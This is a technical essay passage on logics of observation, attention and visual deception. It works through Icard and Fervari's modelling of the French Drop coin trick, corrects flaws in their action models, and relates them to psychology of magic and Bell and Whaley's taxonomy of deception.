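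In their example, a viewer called Ann attends to the passes but not to the gorilla, and believes she is attending to both. Before the film she has no belief about either. Afterwards she correctly believes that there were 15 passes, but still has no belief about whether there was a gorilla.

This does not quite fit the experiment, because people who miss something often conclude that it did not happen. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore give each agent default values. Ann's default is that there is no gorilla. They replace Inertia with a rule that, in every action Ann considers possible, whatever she failed to attend to has its default value, so after the film she believes there was no gorilla.

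Ann ends with a false belief even though everything the film revealed was true. In van Ditmarsch's logic of lying, an honest announcement can mislead only a listener who has already ruled out the actual world. A default can mislead even a viewer who had no false beliefs, because none of her arrows from the actual action leads back to it. Magicians rely on similar assumptions when they expect an audience to take an unremarkable hand for an empty one.

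Defaults can also fail as announcements do. Suppose a friend has told Ann about the gorilla, so she considers only worlds with a gorilla possible, but she becomes absorbed in counting and does not attend to the gorilla. Under the default rule, she considers possible only actions that require there to be no gorilla. None of these actions can happen in a world she considers possible, so she loses all her arrows and believes everything. Belardinelli and Bolander allow a neutral default that preserves an agent's earlier belief, but an agent's default does not depend on what she already believes.

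*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) extends attention from basic propositions to formulas of any kind. An agent can then attend to what one colleague says about p while ignoring what another says about it, or attend to what someone else is attending to. The principle that agents are right about their own attention becomes optional, and a modeller can add it where it suits the case. The paper also puts conditions at both ends of an arrow, where Bolander had earlier put them at one end. This makes the models smaller. For the revelation of a single fact to n agents, a standard action model needs at least 2ⁿ actions, while the size of the paper's model grows linearly with n.

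### Two atoms for each proposition

In both of these later logics, what a scene reveals is always true, so an agent who attends to whether p learns the truth about p. One atom is enough to represent this, because h_b p means that b is looking, and what he sees then depends only on the facts. That is not so in the French Drop, where the spectator sees the coin go into the right hand although it is in the left.

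DLM therefore has two atoms for each agent b and each basic proposition p. The atom o_b p means that b observes that p is the case, and o_b ¬p means that he observes that p is not the case. Each has its own truth value at every world, independent of p and of what b believes. A single axiom, called Obs, connects them:

- o_b p → ¬o_b ¬p.

Nobody observes both that p is true and that p is false. If r means that the coin is in the magician's right hand, a person either observes that r is true, observes that r is false, or observes neither.

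| o_b r | o_b ¬r | Example |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | b sees the coin as being in her right hand |
| false | true | b sees her right hand open and empty |
| false | false | her right hand is closed, or b is looking elsewhere |

The last row shows why "b does not observe r" differs from "b observes not-r". Someone looking at a closed fist observes neither that it holds a coin nor that it is empty. If o_b ¬r were an abbreviation for ¬o_b r, a spectator with his back to the stage would observe that the coin was in neither hand. At the start of Icard and Fervari's model of the trick, the last row describes the spectator's situation for both hands.

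Obs is the only axiom of the static logic that mentions observation, so the logic permits some odd combinations of observations. Let l and r mean that the coin is in the left hand and the right hand. One coin cannot be in both hands, and Icard and Fervari's model of the trick contains no world where it is. But o_b l ∧ o_b r is consistent with Obs, because Obs relates each proposition only to its own negation. A modeller who wants to rule out observing the coin in both hands has to do so separately.

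The atoms also cover only basic facts about the world. Agent b can *believe* that a sees the coin, but DLM has no formula for b *observing* that a sees it. This makes DLM less expressive about vision than Bolander's "i sees j", which lets one agent watch another, or the 2025 logic, in which agents can attend to each other's attention.

Icard and Fervari identify atomic observation with Dretske's simple seeing, but the match is imperfect. Simple seeing is of a thing that has to be there, such as a coin or a hand, while atomic observation is of a proposition, which can be false. They explicitly allow o_b p without p, and give illusions and hallucinations as examples. Their causal explanation, that an object is in view and light from it reaches the eyes, works for a parrot but does not explain how a spectator observes a coin in an empty right hand, since no light reaches him from a coin there.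 In ordinary English, o_b p is closer to "it looks to b as if p".

### What observation implies

Four principles might seem to connect observation with belief and with the facts. None is a law of DLM.

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| o_b p → B_b o_b p | b is aware of whatever he observes |
| B_b o_b p → o_b p | b is never wrong in thinking that he observes something |
| o_b p → p | whatever b observes is true |
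| o_b p → B_b p | b believes whatever he observes |

A model with two worlds, w and v, is enough to refute the first principle. In this model, b observes p at w but not at v, and v is the only world accessible to him from either. At w, he therefore observes p but believes that he does not. If he instead observes p at v but not at w, the model refutes the second principle, because at w he does not observe p but believes that he does.

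Icard and Fervari reject the first principle because it would remove the difference between atomic and epistemic observation. Someone can see a shape in the water without consciously representing what he sees. If every observation came with a belief about itself, the logic could not model the case of the man at the window.

They reject the second principle, arguing that an agent who was never wrong about his own observations could never be misdirected. Their own model of the French Drop does not support this. After the fake pass, the spectator observes that the coin is in the right hand and correctly believes that he observes this, but he is wrong about the coin. The trick therefore requires o_b r → r to fail, but it is compatible with the second principle.

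A better reason to reject the second principle is that people can believe they saw something when they did not, for instance because they have filled in a gap in memory. Similarly, in the attention logics, Ann believes she is attending to whether there is a gorilla when she is not. A spectator can be wrong about how the scene looked to him as well as about what was in it, and a logic with the second principle could not represent this.

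### Epistemic observation

Icard and Fervari define epistemic observation, written O_b p, as atomic observation together with the belief that one observes:

- O_b p := o_b p ∧ B_b o_b p.

Observing *with* believing is introduced informally as a case in which the agent recognises what is in front of him and forms beliefs about it. The formula requires b to believe that he observes p, but not to believe p. Whether it captures the informal notion therefore depends on whether b can believe that he observes p without believing p.

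He can. Let r again mean that the coin is in the right hand, and consider this model.

| World | Coin in right hand (r) | o_b r | o_b ¬r | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | true | false | v |
| v | no | true | false | v |

Agent b's arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean, and the model satisfies Obs, so it meets all of Icard and Fervari's conditions. Agent b observes r at both worlds. The only world accessible to him is v, so he believes that he observes r. Epistemic observation of r therefore holds at both worlds. But r is false at v, so at both worlds b believes that the coin is *not* in the right hand.

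Such a spectator thinks that what he sees is misleading. He is right at v, as a fellow magician in the audience might be, but too suspicious at w, since the coin there is where it appears to be.

Dretske would not say at either world that b sees that the coin is in the right hand, because b does not believe it at w or v, and at v it is also false. The definition of O_b p guarantees neither that b believes p nor that p is true. Icard and Fervari need to allow p to be false, because they want spectators to observe false things epistemically. But allowing b to observe p without believing it does not fit their own description.

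The missing step is trust. If b also believes that the coin is in the right hand *if* he observes it there, then belief in r follows:

- B_b o_b r ∧ B_b(o_b r → r) → B_b r.

Someone who already believes that he observes r believes r if and only if he believes this conditional. So b has to trust his own observation, just as van Ditmarsch's listener had to trust the speaker to be right.

Adding B_b p to the definition would restore the requirement that b believe p, but it would not ensure that he believes it *because* of what he sees. He might observe the coin in the right hand, distrust his eyes, and believe it is there only because a friend told him. DLM, like other logics built on action models, does not record where a belief came from.

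Icard and Fervari also define *strong* epistemic observation, which requires O_b p and that some other agent could truthfully tell or show b that p, after which he would believe p. Even under this definition, b can observe p without believing it. Take world w in the model above, and suppose that agent a, who considers only w possible there, believes r. She can then truthfully tell b that the coin is in the right hand. His only arrow leads to v, where r is false, so tell+ removes it and he believes everything, including r. The formula for strong epistemic observation of r is therefore true at w, although b believes not-r there. Requiring b's beliefs to be consistent after the telling would exclude this case.

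### False seeing and false belief in people

The model of the distrustful spectator is of interest because people do not always believe what they see, as optical illusions show. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines believes that they are equal, but they still look unequal to her. In DLM's terms, she observes something false and believes that she observes it, but does not believe it.

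The viewers who miss the gorilla also form a false belief, though it is harder to say what they observe. On Icard and Fervari's causal account, they observe the gorilla because light from it reaches their eyes. They are then like the man at the window, and they are counterexamples to the principle that people are aware of what they observe. For Belardinelli and Bolander, attention limits and selects what people observe, so these viewers do not observe the gorilla. On both accounts, the false belief does not come from seeing something false. In the model with defaults, it comes from Ann's assumption that she would have noticed a gorilla if there had been one.

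Experiments on conjuring offer examples of both kinds, and *The Psychology of Magic and the Magic of Psychology* (Raz, Olson and Kuhn, 2016) collects several. Anthony Barnhart and Stephen Goldinger tracked spectators' eye movements and found that misdirection can prevent people from seeing an event that is in full view. Tim Smith also recorded eye movements and found that doing a task during a card trick makes people more likely to miss changes in features irrelevant to the task. In both studies spectators fail to observe something, as viewers of the gorilla film do on Belardinelli and Bolander's account.

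Other tricks seem to add an observation. Matthew Tompkins, Andy Woods and Anne Aimola Davies studied the "phantom vanish", in which a magician pretends to make a nonexistent object disappear. Her actions only imply the object, but spectators' assumptions can lead them to perceive it. The vanishing-ball illusion, which Gustav Kuhn and Michael Land studied in 2006, has a similar structure. A magician throws a ball into the air and catches it, then pretends to throw it again, and spectators report seeing it leave her hand. Flip Phillips, Michael Natter and Eric Egan studied how the French Drop itself deceives an audience.

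In DLM, a spectator who says "I saw the ball go up" gives evidence of B_b o_b p, a belief about his own observation. His report does not establish o_b p, because people can be wrong about what they observe. The ball may have looked to him as if it was rising, or he may have expected it to rise and concluded afterwards that he saw it. His report also doesn't show whether he believes that the ball went up. Someone who knows the trick could say that he saw it rise and that it never left her hand. To separate seeing from believing, an experimenter would have to ask both what the spectator saw and what he thinks happened.

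Icard and Fervari suggest that a magician can reinforce the French Drop by talking as she performs it. *Debunked* (2026), a summary from the New York Institute of Technology, describes an experiment on magicians' talk, or patter, by the psychologist Robert Alexander and his co-authors. They used Three-Card Monte, in which a performer shuffles three cards by sleight of hand and challenges viewers to follow the one red card. The researchers asked viewers to identify the red card and tracked their eye movements. The patter had no meaningful effect on misdirection, though the researchers think it may still affect how engaged viewers are and how they feel about the performer.

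The result counts against the idea that patter works by drawing the eyes away from the cards, at least in this trick. It is weaker evidence about the difference between seeing and believing. The eye tracker recorded where viewers looked, and their choice of card indicated where they thought the red one was. A viewer who saw the red card land on the left, suspected a trick and chose the card on the right would give the same answer as one who saw it land on the right.

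## Action models for showing something false

DLM's observation atoms describe how a scene looks to an agent at one moment. A model of a conjuring trick also needs actions that change how the scene looks. DLM has two such actions. In show+, agent a shows agent b something true, and in show−, something false.

An earlier version of the logic, which Icard and Fervari (2020) presented in the talk *Dynamics of Misdirection*, had modalities for both vision and belief. The truth of a modal formula depends on arrows between worlds, so an action can change it by removing arrows. An atom such as o_b p doesn't depend on arrows, so an action can change it only by giving it a new truth value. This is why show+ and show− need postconditions, while tell+ and tell− leave every proposition unchanged.

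### The definitions of show+ and show−

The formula ψ that a shows must be a conjunction of literals, which are basic propositions and their negations. An example is r ∧ ¬l, where l and r again mean that the coin is in the left and the right hand. Showing is restricted in this way because DLM has observation atoms only for basic facts, but a can *tell* b any formula, including one about beliefs.

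Each action model contains an action e, which takes place, and an action f, which b thinks is taking place. The table gives the conditions and effects for every literal ℓ in ψ. (If ℓ is ¬l, then making ℓ true makes l false, and o_b ¬ℓ is o_b l.)

| | show+_a(ψ) | show−_a(ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition of e | ℓ ∧ o_a ℓ | ¬ℓ ∧ o_a ¬ℓ |
| Precondition of f | ¬o_a ¬ℓ | ¬o_b ¬ℓ |
| e makes true | ℓ, o_b ℓ | o_b ℓ |
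| e makes false | o_b ¬ℓ | ℓ, o_b ¬ℓ |
| f makes true | ℓ, o_b ℓ | ℓ, o_a ℓ, o_b ℓ |
| f makes false | o_b ¬ℓ | o_a ¬ℓ, o_b ¬ℓ |
| Arrows for a | from each action to both | e to e, f to f, f to e |
| Arrows for b | e to f, f to f | e to f, f to f |

All other propositions keep their truth values. If there are more spectators, each has the same arrows as b, and what he observes changes in the same way.

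The precondition of e in show− seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it requires the magician to observe the false thing she is showing, so she would be under the illusion herself. According to Icard and Fervari's explanation of the formula, what she shows is false and she observes that it is false. The table follows their explanation.

In show−, e "makes ℓ false", but its precondition already requires ℓ to be false, so the coin stays where it is and only b's observations change. In f, the coin moves and everyone sees it move, so agent b thinks a real transfer has taken place.

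### Preconditions about observation

A liar must believe that what she says is false, even if it is true. In show−, what agent a shows must be false, and she must observe that it is, but the precondition doesn't mention her beliefs. Since observation in DLM does not imply belief, she can meet the precondition without knowing that she is misleading anyone.

Suppose a magician tries to pass the coin honestly but fumbles, and it stays in her left hand. She observes it there because it is in plain view, but she isn't paying attention and believes that she has passed it. The precondition of show−(r ∧ ¬l) holds. Icard and Fervari write the magician's actions with the diamond, ⟨show−⟩, which they take to mean that she performs them intentionally. Here ⟨show−(r ∧ ¬l)⟩o_b r is true, although she had no intention of fooling anyone. The update also leaves her with no accessible world, because she considered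 possible only worlds where the coin is in her right hand, and action e cannot happen in those.

Another restriction is that every literal in ψ must be false. If a magician shows an audience that her sleeve is empty, which is true, and that the coin is in her right hand, which is false, her action is neither show+ nor show−. A modeller has to split it into two successive actions. Magicians regard the mixture as essential. Dariel Fitzkee, who wrote conjuring manuals in the 1940s, described the performer as skilfully mixing the true with the false.

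### Changing facts instead of removing worlds

When a tells b that the coin is in her right hand, he loses his arrows to worlds where it is elsewhere. When she shows him this with show−, he can keep those worlds, but the coin switches hands in them.

The difference matters most for a target who already has an opinion. Suppose someone has told b that the coin is in the left hand, but he has not seen it himself. The only world accessible to him is w, where the coin is in the left hand. If a now says, "It is in my right hand", b loses his only arrow and believes everything. If she instead performs show−(r ∧ ¬l), his arrow leads to (w, f), where the coin has moved to the right hand. He changes his mind, but his beliefs stay consistent because he thinks the world has changed.

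This suits sleight of hand, in which the target is supposed to think that something happened, better than it suits other visual deceptions. Suppose a dealer shows b a forged painting that looks genuine. Agent b starts with two accessible worlds, one in which the painting is genuine and insured and one in which it is forged and uninsured. If the dealer *told* him that the painting was genuine, he would keep only the first world and conclude that it was insured. After show−, both worlds remain accessible, and the painting is genuine in both but insured in only one. He therefore has no belief about whether it is insured, and he no longer believes that it is genuine only if it is insured. In effect, he believes that the painting may have just become genuine. A model of this deception should let him treat what he sees as evidence of how things already were.

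### The fake pass

Icard and Fervari's model of the French Drop begins with three worlds. The magician, a, always observes where the coin is and where it is not, while the spectator, b, observes nothing about either hand.

| World | Coin | a observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, actual | left hand | l, ¬r | w | w, v, u |
| v | right hand | r, ¬l | v | w, v, u |
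| u | neither hand | ¬l, ¬r | u | w, v, u |

The fake pass is show−_a(r ∧ ¬l). Action e requires that the coin be in the left hand and not in the right, and that a observe both facts. Only w meets these conditions. Action f requires that b observe neither ¬r nor l, which is true at all three worlds. Four of the six world-action pairs therefore remain. The postconditions and the rule for arrows give the following model.

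| World | Coin | a observes | b observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w, e), actual | left hand | l, ¬r | r, ¬l | (w, e) | (w, f), (v, f), (u, f) |
| (w, f) | right hand | r, ¬l | r, ¬l | (w, f), (w, e) | (w, f), (v, f), (u, f) |
| (v, f) | right hand | r, ¬l | r, ¬l | (v, f) | (w, f), (v, f), (u, f) |
| (u, f) | right hand | r, ¬l | r, ¬l | (u, f) | (w, f), (v, f), (u, f) |

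At the actual world, the coin is still in the left hand, but b observes it in the right. It is in the right hand at all three worlds accessible to him, so B_b r is true and he has a false belief. He also observes r at all three, so B_b o_b r is true, and his observation of r is epistemic. The magician still believes that the coin is in her left hand, and she believes that b has been fooled. So far, the model gives the results Icard and Fervari want.

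Before the pass, b had no idea where the coin was. He now has a definite belief about it, although the pass eliminated none of the worlds he considered possible. Even u, where neither hand held a coin, has become a world with a coin in the right hand.

### An arrow too many

In the row for (w, f), a has arrows to both (w, f), where the coin is in her right hand, and (w, e), where it is in her left. She therefore has no belief about which hand it is in, which is odd because she has just watched herself move it. Since (w, f) is accessible to b, he does not believe that *she* believes the coin is in her right hand, though a spectator taken in by the trick surely would.

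The cause is a's arrow from f to e in show−. This arrow also breaks one of the conditions that Icard and Fervari impose on every action model, which is that an agent's arrows must be Euclidean. Since a has arrows from f to both f and e, she must also have one from e to f, but she does not. As printed, show− is therefore not an action model of DLM. As a result, negative introspection fails after the product update, because at (w, f) a does not believe that the coin is outside her right hand but considers it possible that she does believe this.

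Removing the arrow from f to e restores the condition. Agent a's relation then has only an arrow from each action to itself, so it is serial, transitive and Euclidean. At (w, f), a considers only (w, f) possible. Agent b now believes that a believes r, and nothing changes at the actual world.

Adding the missing arrow from e to f would also satisfy the condition, but the magician would then have an arrow from (w, e) to (w, f) and would no longer know where she had put the coin. The same four arrows are harmless in tell−, because f requires her to believe what she is saying. In show−, the precondition of f concerns only what *b* observes, so it does not preserve her beliefs in this way.

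### A spectator who has already seen the coin

The fake pass also depends on how the trick begins. In Icard and Fervari's version, the magician shows the audience a coin, shakes her hands and says that it is in one of them. The spectators start with no visual information about which hand holds it. More often, a magician first lets them see the coin in her left hand, because the pass is meant to make it seem to leave that hand.

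DLM can represent this opening by having her perform show+(l ∧ ¬r) at w. Only w satisfies either precondition, so b ends up with one accessible world, where the coin is in the left hand and he observes it there. If she now performs show−(r ∧ ¬l), action f requires that b *not* observe l, which is false at the only world he considers possible. The fake pass therefore leaves him with no accessible worlds, so he believes every formula.

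The precondition of f is meant to ensure that the target cannot observe that what a shows is false. But it applies to the moment before the action, when seeing the coin in the left hand does not prevent the target from seeing it move to the right. It is also unnecessary, since the postconditions of f remove b's old observations. Replacing it with ⊤ gives the expected result in both versions of the trick.

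A smaller example in Icard and Fervari's paper does not reveal the problem, because in it agent b is unsure whether he observes p or ¬p. When agent a falsely shows him ¬p, this removes the worlds where he observed p but leaves him with others.

### The reveal

At the end, the magician lets the audience see where the coin is. Icard and Fervari represent this by applying show+_a(l ∧ ¬r) to the model that results from the fake pass. They write that the spectator then observes the coin in the left hand, believes that it is there, and believes that he observes it there, so his observations and beliefs are both correct.

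The printed definitions, worked through by hand, do not support the part about belief. Action e requires the coin to be in the left hand and a to observe this, which is true only at (w, e). Action f requires that a *not* observe the opposite of what she shows, so she must observe neither ¬l nor r, which is also true at (w, e). But at (w, f), (v, f) and (u, f) she observes both, because f in the fake pass made o_a r and o_a ¬l true. The update therefore removes these three worlds, which were the only ones accessible to b.

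| World | Coin | a observes | b observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((w, e), e), actual | left hand | l, ¬r | l, ¬r | both worlds | none |
| ((w, e), f) | left hand | l, ¬r | l, ¬r | both worlds | none |

The observations are right. Icard and Fervari summarise the trick in one long formula, which is true because its last line mentions only the atoms o_b l and o_b ¬r. The statements about belief are also true, but only because b now believes every formula, including that the coin is in the left hand, that it is in the right hand and that it is in neither. The magician, who has two accessible worlds and no false beliefs, believes that b's beliefs are inconsistent.

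Removing the arrow from f to e in show− makes no difference here, because it affects only a's beliefs. It also doesn't help if a just opens her empty right hand, as she normally does at the trick's climax. In show+(¬r), action f requires that a not observe r, but she observes r at every world accessible to b.

This problem arises after any show−_a(ψ), because the target then considers only worlds where a observes every literal in ψ. If she later shows him the opposite with show+, f requires her not to observe those literals. A deceiver who tries to undo her visual deception by showing the target the truth therefore leaves him with inconsistent beliefs. Telling him the truth has the same effect, since he has no accessible world where it is true.

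Genuine and false showing should look alike to the target, but in DLM b thinks a different action is taking place in each case. In van Ditmarsch's logic, by contrast, the listener's arrows lead to the same truthful action whether or not the speaker is honest, and the same is true of tell+ and tell−. For show−, f can happen wherever b has not already observed the opposite, and it moves the coin. For show+, f can happen only where a does not observe the opposite. As a result, if a spectator rightly believes that the coin is in the left hand but has not seen it, the magician can falsely show him that it is in the right and his beliefs stay consistent. If he *wrongly* believes that it is in the left and thinks the magician sees it there, he loses all his arrows when she honestly shows it in the right.

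Replacing the precondition of f in show+ with ⊤ would let b keep his three worlds, and f would put the coin in the left hand in each. But show+ does not change what a observes, so b would believe that the coin is in her left hand and that she sees it in her right. Giving f the postconditions for a's observations that it has in show− would correct this. His beliefs would then be consistent, and he would be right about where the coin is. But in every world he considers possible, the coin would have just moved from the right hand to the left, when in fact it never moved.

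### Axioms, completeness and the loss of consistency

Icard and Fervari give a complete set of axioms for their logic in two stages. The static part, without actions, has the axioms of propositional logic, the axiom Obs and the usual axioms for belief: agents believe the logical consequences of what they believe, have positive and negative introspection, and have consistent beliefs. This system proves exactly the formulas that are true in every model satisfying the conditions on arrows and observations.

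For the full language, they add four reduction axioms. The rule for belief after an action, given earlier, is one of them. Two others deal with "not" and "and", and the remaining one deals with atoms, including observation atoms:

- [A,e]p is equivalent to pre(e) → post(e)(p).

Applying these repeatedly turns any formula about what would hold after an action into a formula about what holds before it. Since the static part of the logic is complete, the whole logic is complete too.

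The reduction axioms also show how much DLM assumes about the spectator. For example, the formula [show−_a(r)]B_b r means that b will believe r after a falsely shows it to him.

1. By the rule for belief, it is equivalent to pre(e) → B_b [f]r, since b's only arrow from e leads to f. (Here [f] is short for the box with the same action model and f in place of e.)
2. By the rule for atoms, [f]r is equivalent to pre(f) → ⊤, because f makes r true. This is true everywhere.
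3. Everyone believes what is true everywhere, so the original formula is valid.

The action show− assumes that b trusts his own eyes, just as tell− assumes that the hearer trusts the speaker to be right. Whatever b believed beforehand, he ends up believing what he is shown. DLM can represent the distrustful spectator of the previous section, who observes the coin in the right hand but believes it is elsewhere, but show− never produces that state. A fellow magician in the audience who knows the trick either falls for it or ends up with inconsistent beliefs.

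Icard and Fervari list as valid the related principle that if a epistemically observes ¬p and then falsely shows b that p, b will epistemically observe p. The same kind of calculation shows that the condition on a's observation is unnecessary. Action f makes o_b p true at every world accessible to b, so b believes that he observes p whatever a believed about her own observation.

To prove completeness for the full language, Icard and Fervari drop seriality, and with it the axiom that beliefs are consistent, because an update can leave an agent with no accessible world. The arrows in their models need only be transitive and Euclidean. The logic therefore allows the spectator to believe that the coin is in both hands and in neither. The proof also assumes that every action model meets the conditions on arrows, and show− meets them only after a's extra arrow is removed.

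Other logics of belief change share this difficulty. Van Ditmarsch points out that when each agent's arrows form an equivalence relation, as in standard models of knowledge, every update preserves the conditions on them. Updates may not preserve the weaker conditions used for belief. He describes two earlier responses. Guillaume Aucher identified the formulas that drive an agent "crazy", so that a modeller could avoid them. David Steiner let an agent ignore any news that contradicts his beliefs. Steiner's approach is reasonable for testimony, but it would be strange for the French Drop, because the spectator would see the coin in the magician's open left hand and still believe it was in her right.

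### Recovering from the trick

The spectator needs a way to give up his false belief. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) illustrate the general problem with an example. Alice believes she locked her office door, but Bob tells her it was open, and she trusts him. A standard product update makes her beliefs inconsistent, just as the reveal makes b's inconsistent.

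The usual remedy is a plausibility ordering, as in the example of the three cups. Belardinelli and Zhang's version gives each agent one ordering of all the worlds in the model. This suits b, whose beliefs are the same at every world after the pass. The magician's beliefs vary with the location of the coin, so the model can keep her arrows instead. The update rule is the same as before and puts the plausibility of the action ahead of that of the world.

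Suppose b finds w, v and u equally plausible, and finds a real transfer (f) more plausible than a fake one (e). After the pass, he orders the four surviving worlds as follows:

- most plausible: (w, f), (v, f) and (u, f), where the coin is in the right hand
- least plausible: (w, e), where it is in the left

Agent b still believes r, but his ordering now includes the actual world. When the magician performs show+(l ∧ ¬r), only (w, e) satisfies the preconditions, so only the two worlds that result from it remain. In both, the coin is in the left hand and b observes it there. He now believes l, does not believe r, and is right about what he sees. Only b's ordering of e and f has changed in the definitions of the two actions, so the reveal fails in DLM because b rules out the fake pass rather than merely considering it unlikely.

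Plausibility orderings also have limits. In a variant of the story about Alice, Bob says only that her door *might* be open, and she stops believing that it is locked without coming to believe that it is open. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility update can produce this change. To suspend judgement, Alice must find a locked-world and an open-world equally plausible, and no other world more plausible than these. But she started by finding the locked-world more plausible. The update ranks the two worlds by the plausibility of the actions paired with them, and keeps her old order if the actions are equally plausible, so the worlds never tie.

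Their alternative uses ordinary arrows. After a public announcement that φ might be false, an agent who believed φ gains arrows to every world where φ is false. An agent who did not believe φ keeps the arrows she had.

This can also make the reveal work. Suppose that after the fake pass someone in the audience calls out, "It might not be in her right hand!" Agent b believes r, so he gains an arrow to every world where r is false, which here is only the actual world, (w, e). He now considers all four worlds possible and has no belief about which hand the coin is in. If the magician then performs show+(l ∧ ¬r), b's new arrow survives and the other three disappear. He believes that the coin is in the left hand, and his beliefs are consistent. If he had still been confident that the coin was in her right hand, the same action would have left him believing everything.

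### Surprise

The climax of a trick should surprise the spectator as well as correct his beliefs, and Icard and Fervari argue that DLM can also express this surprise. The spectator epistemically observes r and ¬l after the fake pass, then l and ¬r after the reveal. They call the result mismatch-based surprise, following work by Emiliano Lorini and Cristiano Castelfranchi. If the magician had opened her hand to show a banknote instead of a coin, the spectator would have felt astonishment.

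By the calculation above, the belief half of his second epistemic observation is uninformative, because he believes both that he observes the coin in the left hand and that he observes it in the right. The contrast therefore depends only on the atoms, unless b's beliefs are revised in one of the ways just described.

Even with that repaired, a reversal of observations is not enough for surprise. Someone who watches a coin pass openly from the right hand to the left also observes r and ¬l, then l and ¬r, but has no reason to be surprised. The spectator of the French Drop is surprised because he expected the coin to be in the right hand when it opened. DLM has no operator for expectation. A modeller could instead use b's belief that he will observe r if the magician opens her right hand, but Icard and Fervari compare only what he observes before and after.

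### Impossibility

Surprise also differs from the feeling that something impossible has happened. When the magician opens her right hand and it is empty, the revising spectator follows his ordering straight to (w, e), the world where she kept the coin in her left. He is surprised, but he has also worked out the method, so the trick has failed.

Wally Smith, Frank Dignum and Liz Sonenberg set out to explain the feeling of impossibility in 2016. People misperceive things all the time, they observe, and normally think nothing of it, because they know that their senses and attention are fallible. A successful trick has to block that explanation. Their account describes a trick as two sequences of events that run in parallel:

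- The effect sequence consists of the states and actions that the spectator believes in.
- The method sequence consists of the states and actions that the magician understands to be taking place.

The spectator experiences a situation as impossible when he believes ψ because of what he now perceives, but expects Φ because of what he remembers, and ψ and Φ cannot both be true. He expects Φ because he believes that the earlier states were as he took them to be, that certain actions were then performed, and that those actions would normally lead to Φ.

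Their main example is Turnabout, a trick by Martin Gardner. Ten coins form a triangle that points towards the spectator. The magician covers them with a sheet of paper, slides it back a little to remind him which way the triangle points, and covers them again. She then turns the paper half a circle. When she takes it away, the triangle points in the opposite direction. She has secretly moved only three coins, two while covering the triangle the second time and one while turning the paper.

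The method has to look like the effect throughout the trick. Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg distinguish four relationships between method and effect, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Relationship | How the spectator could find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | by looking more closely | a faked ten of diamonds has only nine diamonds on it |
| Perceptual equivalence | by intervening | a face-down card is the two of clubs, not the queen of diamonds |
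| Structural equivalence | by comparing the scene with a memory of an earlier one | a face-down card came from the bottom of the pack, not the top |
| Congruence | there is nothing to find out | the face-down card is the one he thinks it is |

In Turnabout, the secret moves are only similar to the innocent ones, but they are brief. The covered coins are on view for longer, but the spectator cannot tell how they are arranged until someone lifts the paper. At the end, he may examine everything, but he could discover the method only if he remembered exactly how individual coins had looked or lain.

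The French Drop fits the same scheme. The fake pass is similar to a real one, but a close observer might notice the difference. The closed right hand is perceptually equivalent to a hand with a coin in it. When the hand opens, the spectator correctly perceives that it is empty, which contradicts what he expects from his memory of the pass.

DLM has counterparts for much of this. Action e belongs to the method sequence and action f to the effect sequence. After the pass, the method sequence has reached (w, e) and the effect sequence has reached the three worlds accessible to b. But b's arrow from e to f is part of the definition of show−, and the model does not represent whether he would notice the difference if he looked harder or if the magician held the pose for another second. The four relationships address this question, so they can explain why some fake passes fail.

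Although b believes both r and ¬r after the reveal, this inconsistency does not capture the feeling of impossibility. Alice's beliefs are also inconsistent after Bob's remark about her door, yet an unlocked office does not seem impossible. An agent with no accessible worlds also believes every other contradiction, including ones unrelated to coins. Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg confine the conflict by treating perception-based belief and memory-based expectation as separate attitudes. The spectator can hold ψ in one and its negation in the other without drawing any further conclusions.

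Their account is less exact than DLM in other respects. They use propositional dynamic logic, a formalism for reasoning about computer programs, only to describe the important steps. They do not define a full semantics, so their formulas cannot be checked by calculation as the reveal can. They also say little about what the magician thinks the spectator believes, which DLM's nested operators can express.

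The largest difference is that DLM's formulas can describe beliefs about present facts and about what would hold after possible future actions, but not beliefs about what has already happened. At the end of Turnabout, the triangle really does point away from the spectator, and he sees and believes that it does. His mistake is about how it came to point that way. Unless a modeller adds propositions that record which coin lies where, or what the magician has done, DLM cannot express any mistake he is still making about the coins.

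## Simulation and dissimulation

In the French Drop, the magician hides the coin by palming it in her left hand while pretending to pass it to her right. Icard and Fervari call the hiding dissimulation and the pretended pass simulation. Their action show− covers only the pretended pass. They give a separate formula for the hiding, and they argue that anyone who successfully simulates something false also dissimulates something true.

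The distinction comes from Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, who both studied deception in war. Whaley set it out in a 1982 article, *Toward a General Theory of Deception*. That year the two also published *Cheating* under the joint pseudonym J. Barton Bowyer. A later edition, *Cheating and Deception*, used their own names.

### Six ways to deceive

Bell and Whaley define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality. A deceiver either hides the real or shows the false, and can do each in three ways.

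| | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiding the real** | | |
| Masking | makes it blend into its surroundings | A Soviet submarine sails to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covers its own. |
| Repackaging | makes it look like something else | A navy disguises a warship as a small freighter. |
| Dazzling | blurs it, when the target knows it is there | General Patton's staff send marching orders to five "Third Armies", four of them imaginary. |
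| **Showing the false** | | |
| Mimicking | copies some feature of a real thing | A hunter blows a duck call. |
| Inventing | makes up something new | British agents let a corpse wash up in Spain as a fictitious officer carrying false papers. |
| Decoying | offers a false alternative, when the target knows something is coming | A quarterback looks left and runs right. |

Dazzling and decoying are both used on targets who are already alert. Dazzling makes the target less certain of the truth, while decoying makes him more certain of something false. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance, describes a similar division by Daniel and Herbig, in which deception can increase ambiguity by confusing the target or decrease it by making one wrong alternative more attractive.

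Bell and Whaley distinguish repackaging from mimicking by the purpose of the disguise. A bark bug looks like bark so that birds will leave it alone, which they count as repackaging, while a praying mantis looks like a stick so that prey will come close, which they count as mimicking. An action model does not represent what a disguise is for.

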